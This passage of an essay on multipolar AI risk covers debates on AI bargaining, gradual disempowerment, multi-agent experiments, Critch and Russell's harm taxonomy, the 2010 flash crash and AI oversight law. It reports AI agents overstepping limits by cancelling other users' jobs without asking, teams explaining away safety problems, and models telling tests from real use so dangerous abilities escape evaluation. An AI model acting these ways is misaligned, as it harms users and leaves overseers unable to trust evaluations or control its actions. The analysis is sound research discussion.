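One commenter tried to build a counterexample from Flash War, Critch's story of two automated deterrents. In this version, the military systems are loyal but bad at bargaining. They sincerely advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats, the governments agree, and a war starts and moves too fast for people to stop. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to incompetent systems, and expected that any AI capable enough for the job would forecast the danger. The commenter answered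 that leaders might see a system do well in many other areas and wrongly assume it was good at this one too. That seems a realistic mistake, especially for a government that fears its rival is already delegating. Shulman's argument therefore holds only if the advisers are good at strategy as well as honest, and leaders can tell whether they are.

Kosoy tentatively expected AI to help with the bargaining. Once single-single alignment worked, people could ask their AI systems to design more cooperative ones, and the systems would have a reason to become more cooperative if they thought their counterparts might do the same. Kosoy wanted more research on this.

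### Critch's estimates and owners who do not mind

In the exchange with Shulman, Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom ending in extinction this century at 10% or more. In such a race, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until people died out against their will. Critch gave a unipolar takeover at most about a 3% chance. Both figures were lower than Critch's estimates from three years earlier, because AI researchers had begun to discuss such dangers more openly and governments were pressing the industry to accept regulation.

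By October 2024 Critch had become far more pessimistic. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result. Critch added a further 50% chance that people would survive that stage but die out more slowly as they gradually ceded the Earth to AI, for a total of 85% by about 2050. These figures don't strictly contradict the earlier ones, since "at least 10%" has no upper limit and the categories differ. They are Critch's own judgement and are not derived from a model.

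The reasoning behind the 50% also changes the argument about alignment. Critch now expects a minority of people to accept AI as humanity's successor and to gain power as they automate the economy. Their AI systems may obey them perfectly. Critch hinted at this in 2021, remarking that the production-minded group's technology was aligned with its members even though the members were not aligned with human survival. Making AI obedient would not stop owners like these, so Christiano's argument about betrayed shareholders does not apply to this version.

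The argument relies instead on Critch's estimate, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. The sample is informal, and agreeing with an idea in conversation is very different from acting on it. A commenter under Critch's 2024 post pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. To win, Critch's minority would have to outgrow everyone else before the others understood what was happening. The argument therefore depends again on how fast careless actors outcompete careful ones, and Christiano's calculation suggests this happens slowly.

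### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a different reason why aligned systems might not be enough. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought to function. That need gives ordinary people influence even when they aren't trying to exert it. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it.

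If AI replaces most human work, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies have less reason to serve people who no longer earn wages, and striking workers lose their leverage. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

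A perfectly loyal company looks after its owners, such as Christiano's shareholders, but most people own little and depend on wages. Governments could give them shares or an income, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might then remain rich while losing influence. They call this relative disempowerment and count it as a serious loss. Christiano's careful saver is in a mild version of that position, with far more wealth but a smaller share of the total. Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on whether people with a small share can still protect what they have.

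*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on an online forum, includes a guess that catastrophe from gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment. It also questions the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad, since aligned systems might be less selfish and more competent than the people they replace. This is a fair challenge to treating every loss of human control as a harm, but people would need some way to take the decisions back if the systems turned out worse than promised.

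Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out organised resistance. The feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all make matters worse, whereas people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes reverse course. Jedlička expects major social conflict, possibly before the technology has had much effect, because people will react to what they think is coming. The criticism of the one-sided loops is sound. The suggestion that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about opposition is less fair, since they explain why they think it might fail. The objection also does little to support the view that alignment is enough, because the protection it describes comes from politics rather than from alignment.

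The main uncertainty is whether AI representatives would solve collective problems in people's favour, even if everyone had a fully aligned one. In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author said they might not, but was not certain. The co-author thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In an arms race, for example, AI diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might compete to make binding threats before the other side does. Shulman and Kosoy assume they would negotiate a settlement, but nobody has yet been able to observe such diplomats.

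### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers can already test a smaller claim, that AI systems which behave well alone will also behave well together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the required 27 would bring the average to at least $1,445.

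In one condition a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a manager divided it among eight coders who could not message one another. All nine agents on the team ran on the same model and shared the same goals. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's, which meant 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop on another task, so greater capability did not consistently widen the gap.

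The coders mostly stuck to their own parts. Teams were less likely to check whether the complete system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. Critch and Russell use the same term for a type of risk in which no unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The team did as well as the single agent again when the manager wrote a safety document for everyone and gave one coder authority to fix problems anywhere in the system.

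This is good evidence that training each agent to behave well doesn't guarantee good behaviour from the group. But all nine agents worked for one client, who could reorganise them at will, so their situation was more like the divided responsibilities inside Uber than the competition between companies in the Production Web.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested agents that each looked after only their own job. One of two computer servers had recovered from a failure, and the agents saw correct evidence of this. In one test, nine jobs remained. The recovered server could finish six of them and the other server two, but all nine agents, running Claude Haiku 5.5, chose the recovered server in every one of 24 trials. Three jobs failed while the second server stood idle. The agents made the same choice because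 they reasoned alike, not because of self-interest, since an agent that switched would have been certain to succeed. With two other models, giving the agents different identifying numbers, without telling them what the numbers were for, spread the jobs better.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to Critch's concern by studying agents that served users with conflicting wishes. Across 77 scenarios, they compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator serving everybody. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, while the coordinator reached 64%. Teams that could not communicate reached 7%. In larger teams many agents never acted,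 while some models from other developers cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

These low totals aren't quite bargaining failures in Critch's sense, because a coordinator can raise the total by sacrificing one person's unimportant jobs, and that person may prefer the team to the coordinator. Still, the result shows that giving everyone a capable personal agent can waste much of a shared resource, even when the agents are free to talk to each other.

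The remedies were again fairly simple. Adding a team lead improved results on the computing task at every team size. In another task, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic calendar and rebook the patients who were displaced. Paliskara and colleagues told the team's agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. With Opus 5, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. They describe giving these instructions only to the teams, so the coordinator might also have done better with them.

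Kosoy and Shulman could take some encouragement from this, since agents with better instructions overcame much of the problem under the same owners. But none of these experiments included companies that could lose customers by being careful, and in each the experimenters could change every agent's instructions at once. In Critch's story, nobody can do that for all the boards, so they need a bargain.

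## Harm with no single accountable creator: the TASRA taxonomy and oversight of the whole

Before companies can strike such a bargain, somebody has to notice the harm and decide who should be held accountable for it. To address both tasks, Critch and Russell's *TASRA* classifies societal-scale harms (harms to a whole society or to large numbers of individuals and groups) by who created the technology and what the creators expected. It also proposes ways to detect harm that no single company causes.

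### Five questions and six types

The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure they want to avoid and apply one test after another until every possible circumstance has its own branch. Critch and Russell start from an AI technology that has harmed society and ask up to five questions in order, stopping at the first "no", which determines the type of risk.

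| Question | Answer | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms crash the stock market |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks onto the internet |
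| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust one another |
| Did they intend harm? | No | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that harms its users |
| Were they acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | Someone converts a delivery drone to carry explosives |
| | Yes | 6. State weaponization | An army uses armed drones for mass killing |

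The tree is exhaustive because every harm must get a yes or a no at each question. Critch and Russell warn that this guarantees very little. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it wouldn't be useful. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

Even with a complete decision tree, people will classify a harm the same way only if they agree on the answers, and Critch and Russell do not define "major" or "substantial". People within a company may also expect different things. In Critch and Russell's story of wilful indifference, a firm called X-corp automatically tests changes to its product and keeps those that attract users. The system learns to grow by making users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, and one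 arranges an outside audit, but the auditors cannot interpret the system and find no fault. Whether X-corp "expected" harm depends on whether one counts the expectations of those employees or of their managers.

Two of the other stories show how a well-meaning developer can test a product and still miss the harm. In the first, during a six-month trial, users of an advice chatbot almost never regret using it. After its release, more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and because whole groups of friends hear the same advice, they leave their jobs and colleges together. The developer did not see this in the trial because it had not recruited groups of friends. Critch and Russell suggest that systems should become more cautious as the number of copies grows. For example, a bot can safely send one person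 to Central Park for lunch, but a million copies giving the same advice would produce a terrible crowd.

In the second story, an email assistant learns from how often people send its suggested replies. People send more of these replies when the assistant makes them nervous about offending someone, so it gradually encourages secrecy and suspicion. It takes years for everyone to notice. In a variant, governments use similar software to negotiate treaties. The software settles immediate disputes in ways that satisfy the staff involved, but it makes the agreements so complicated that the governments can't manage without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent.

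### Diffusion of responsibility

Critch and Russell illustrate their first type with two stories, the Production Web and Self-Fulfilling Pessimism. In the second, scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Courts try to ban this on privacy grounds but struggle because the data are openly available.

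Innocent people who resemble past offenders then can't find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate. Since unemployment predicts property crime, they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests reaches social media, the algorithm learns from it, and the same people find it even harder to get jobs. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the predictions might well find them improving as the harm grew.

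The story doesn't fit its type neatly. The scientists who wrote the algorithm are a unified group, so a strict reader could answer "yes" to the first question and classify the harm as bigger than expected. Critch and Russell describe diffuse responsibility for the technology's "creation or use", but their question mentions only creation. The broader wording makes more sense here, because employers and police did much of the damage.

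Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. They add that people were able to intervene afterwards and reverse the damage, which is only partly right. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the main indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next few minutes (Schapiro 2010, *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*). People intervened afterwards by cancelling more than 20,000 trades, many of them made at a penny a share or less.

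The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their joint staff report that autumn. Investors were already nervous about European debt when one institution set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders and others bought them at first. According to CNNMoney (2010), the algorithm sold faster as trading volume rose, although higher volume doesn't necessarily mean more willing buyers. Buyers became scarce in the futures market and then in individual stocks. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

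In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded alone in London. Sarao had been "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the CFTC (2016), he later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

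According to the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, his program kept up false sell orders worth between $170 million and $200 million for more than two hours, 20–29% of all the sell orders on display. He switched it off at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just before the steepest fall, but kept placing other false orders until 2:45. The court found that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. Regulators had earlier found that such an imbalance helped drain the market of buyers, which, together with other events, led to the crash.

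Sarao used the program 3,653 times in about five years. While it ran, prices fell on average by more than one "tick", the smallest step a price can take. He ran it for unusually long on the day of the crash, so the comparison isn't perfect, but his spoofing clearly didn't crash the market by itself. The flash crash therefore still belongs under diffusion of responsibility, because no one was primarily accountable for the whole event, even though one man's crime made it more likely.

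### Two cases that strain the tree

Suppose an AI company knowingly releases a risky system because its rivals are about to do the same. The company is a unified creator, expects a major impact, foresees the danger and doesn't want anyone to get hurt, so TASRA would classify the risk as wilful indifference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask whether the danger would fall much if this company held back. If the danger wouldn't fall much, "indifference" is a poor description, because a company that worried constantly about the danger might make the same choice.

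The classification also depends on how broadly one defines the technology. One company's model falls under wilful indifference, but the technology that the whole industry is building falls under diffusion of responsibility, because no unified group is accountable for it. Critch and Russell's remedies fit the second classification better, because they want safe methods to become worldwide standards that companies cannot ignore, which would also bind each company's rivals.

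The converted delivery drone raises a different problem. Critch and Russell discuss it under criminal weaponization, but their questions are about what the creators intended, and the drone's makers only wanted to deliver parcels. Strictly, the harm should count as bigger or worse than expected, or as wilful indifference if the makers foresaw it. Their diagram lists "an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype" under bigger than expected.

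One could defend the tree by counting the criminal as the creator of a new, modified technology. This works for someone who rewrites a drone's software but not for a fraudster who uses an ordinary chatbot unmodified. The remedy Critch and Russell propose is also one the original developer would have to carry out. For instance, a company releasing a tool that describes photographs could add a filter that refuses pictures of people, then scramble the combined code so that nobody could remove the filter. They acknowledge that the most secure methods of scrambling code are still too slow to be practical. So even when a criminal is to blame, the developer may be best placed to prevent the harm, and a taxonomy based on accountability can hide this.

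### Regulation, oversight and a new discipline

Critch and Russell say three problems need solving. One is regulatory: how to govern algorithms, and the ways people interact with them, as governments now govern food and drugs. Nobody can taste a little lead in one meal, but lead builds up over many meals and damages mental health, so the US Food and Drug Administration tests products and requires shops to keep clear records. To classify algorithms in a similar way, Critch and Russell suggest adapting UML, a standard language for diagramming computer systems. The food analogy helps with slow harms such as the email assistant's, but it works less well for the advice chatbot, which did no harm to the individuals who tried it but became harmful once all their friends had it too.

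The oversight problem is to create one or more institutions that watch "the algorithmic economy", meaning the worldwide behaviour of algorithms and its effects. They would regularly assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. Companies would file auditable reports on their use of computing and communications, as they already do for money and controlled substances. The institutions would need what Critch and Russell call a "global report of computing and communications activity" to see how it all fits together.

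Auditing companies individually would not be enough, because a harmful pattern may be one that no company has a duty to prevent or is able to see. In the Production Web, an auditor of any one firm might find a thriving business with low prices. To recognize the danger, someone would have to see how much the automated firms traded with one another and how little they still needed from anyone else.

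The third problem is interpreting the global report, which Critch and Russell think will take a new technical discipline that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. They leave open who should receive the report, but suggest the whole public, government agencies, an international non-governmental organisation or a professional standards body. They also don't say which patterns should cause alarm or who could order a company to stop. Figures for computing use alone would not show whether there is cause for alarm, since a data centre may use as much power designing medicines as it does running a firm that is no longer accountable to anyone.

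American stock trading offers a small-scale precedent. Investigators needed nearly five months to publish their full account of the flash crash. Schapiro explained that trading venues kept records in different formats, with clocks that didn't match, and that the SEC had proposed a "consolidated audit trail" to follow trading across all of them. The audit trail's annual cost has since risen from an estimated $55.8 million to over $248 million, according to the law firm Katten, and in April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to abolish it. The SEC (2026) named cost, privacy, civil liberties and cybersecurity among its concerns. Its chairman said that recent reforms had made the system cheaper and narrower but that it needed further changes, as Markets Media (2026) reported. A worldwide report on computing would cost more and intrude further than this system, which covers one industry in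 one country, where the regulator already had authority over the exchanges.

### What present laws watch

In 2023 Critch and Russell complained that the United States had no powerful regulator for algorithms. Several states have since imposed duties on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier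 AI* (July 2026).

These laws address part of the regulatory problem but provide little oversight of the whole. An incident report depends on something going wrong at an identifiable company. Nothing in the advice chatbot story would obviously count as an incident, because the software works properly and people leave their jobs by choice.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses the term "systemic risk" but applies it to particular models. It defines this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, with a significant effect on the EU market or on society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

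Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "systemic risk" differently from the EU in the *International AI Safety Report*. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place effects on jobs and human autonomy in the systemic group. The EU would therefore clearly class a model that could help someone build a biological weapon as a systemic risk, while Bengio and colleagues would class it under malicious use. Mass unemployment caused by hundreds of ordinary AI products fits their systemic category, but the EU's definition requires tracing the harm to the special capabilities of one model, which would be hard. A government could comply fully with the EU's rules on systemic risk without anyone monitoring that kind of harm.

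Financial authorities have gone further towards monitoring a whole sector. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. One concern is that many institutions may depend on the same few AI suppliers, a risk that an inspector could miss by examining one bank at a time. The board found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked common definitions and good data.

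### Watching developers or watching society

The main advantage of overseeing developers is that a regulator knows who has to act. A developer can test a model before release, delay it if the results are bad and pay a fine if it conceals them. Early tests can prevent harm, whereas social statistics usually record it afterwards. But the tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. The experiments with teams of agents also suggest that even improved tests of single models would miss harms that come from combinations of models.

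Society-wide indicators could reveal such harms even when one company is fully accountable. A survey of young adults might have revealed the advice chatbot's effects sooner than any inspection of its code. But it is hard to tell what caused a change. Unemployment rises for many reasons, and by the time researchers had ruled out other causes, people might depend on the technology. Investigators of the flash crash had a record of orders and trades, and almost five years still passed before anyone arrested Sarao. Nobody keeps comparable records of the advice chatbots give or the deals automated firms make.

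Regulators can sometimes act without settling who was to blame. Less than two weeks after the crash, the SEC published proposals to halt trading in certain individual stocks if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. About a month later, exchanges began a trial with the stocks in the S&P 500, and in September they extended it to those in the Russell 1000, a broader index. These "circuit breakers" require an authority with power over every exchange, and no body has such power over the world's AI companies. Critch and Russell point out that a national rule might only move the activity elsewhere.

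Circuit breakers are also practical because a short halt in trading does little damage. Stopping the Production Web would do far more. Even in the best ending Critch and Russell imagine, people shut it down and then endure decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. An oversight body would therefore have to act before a shutdown would do that much damage, when most of its indicators would probably show falling prices and rising living standards.
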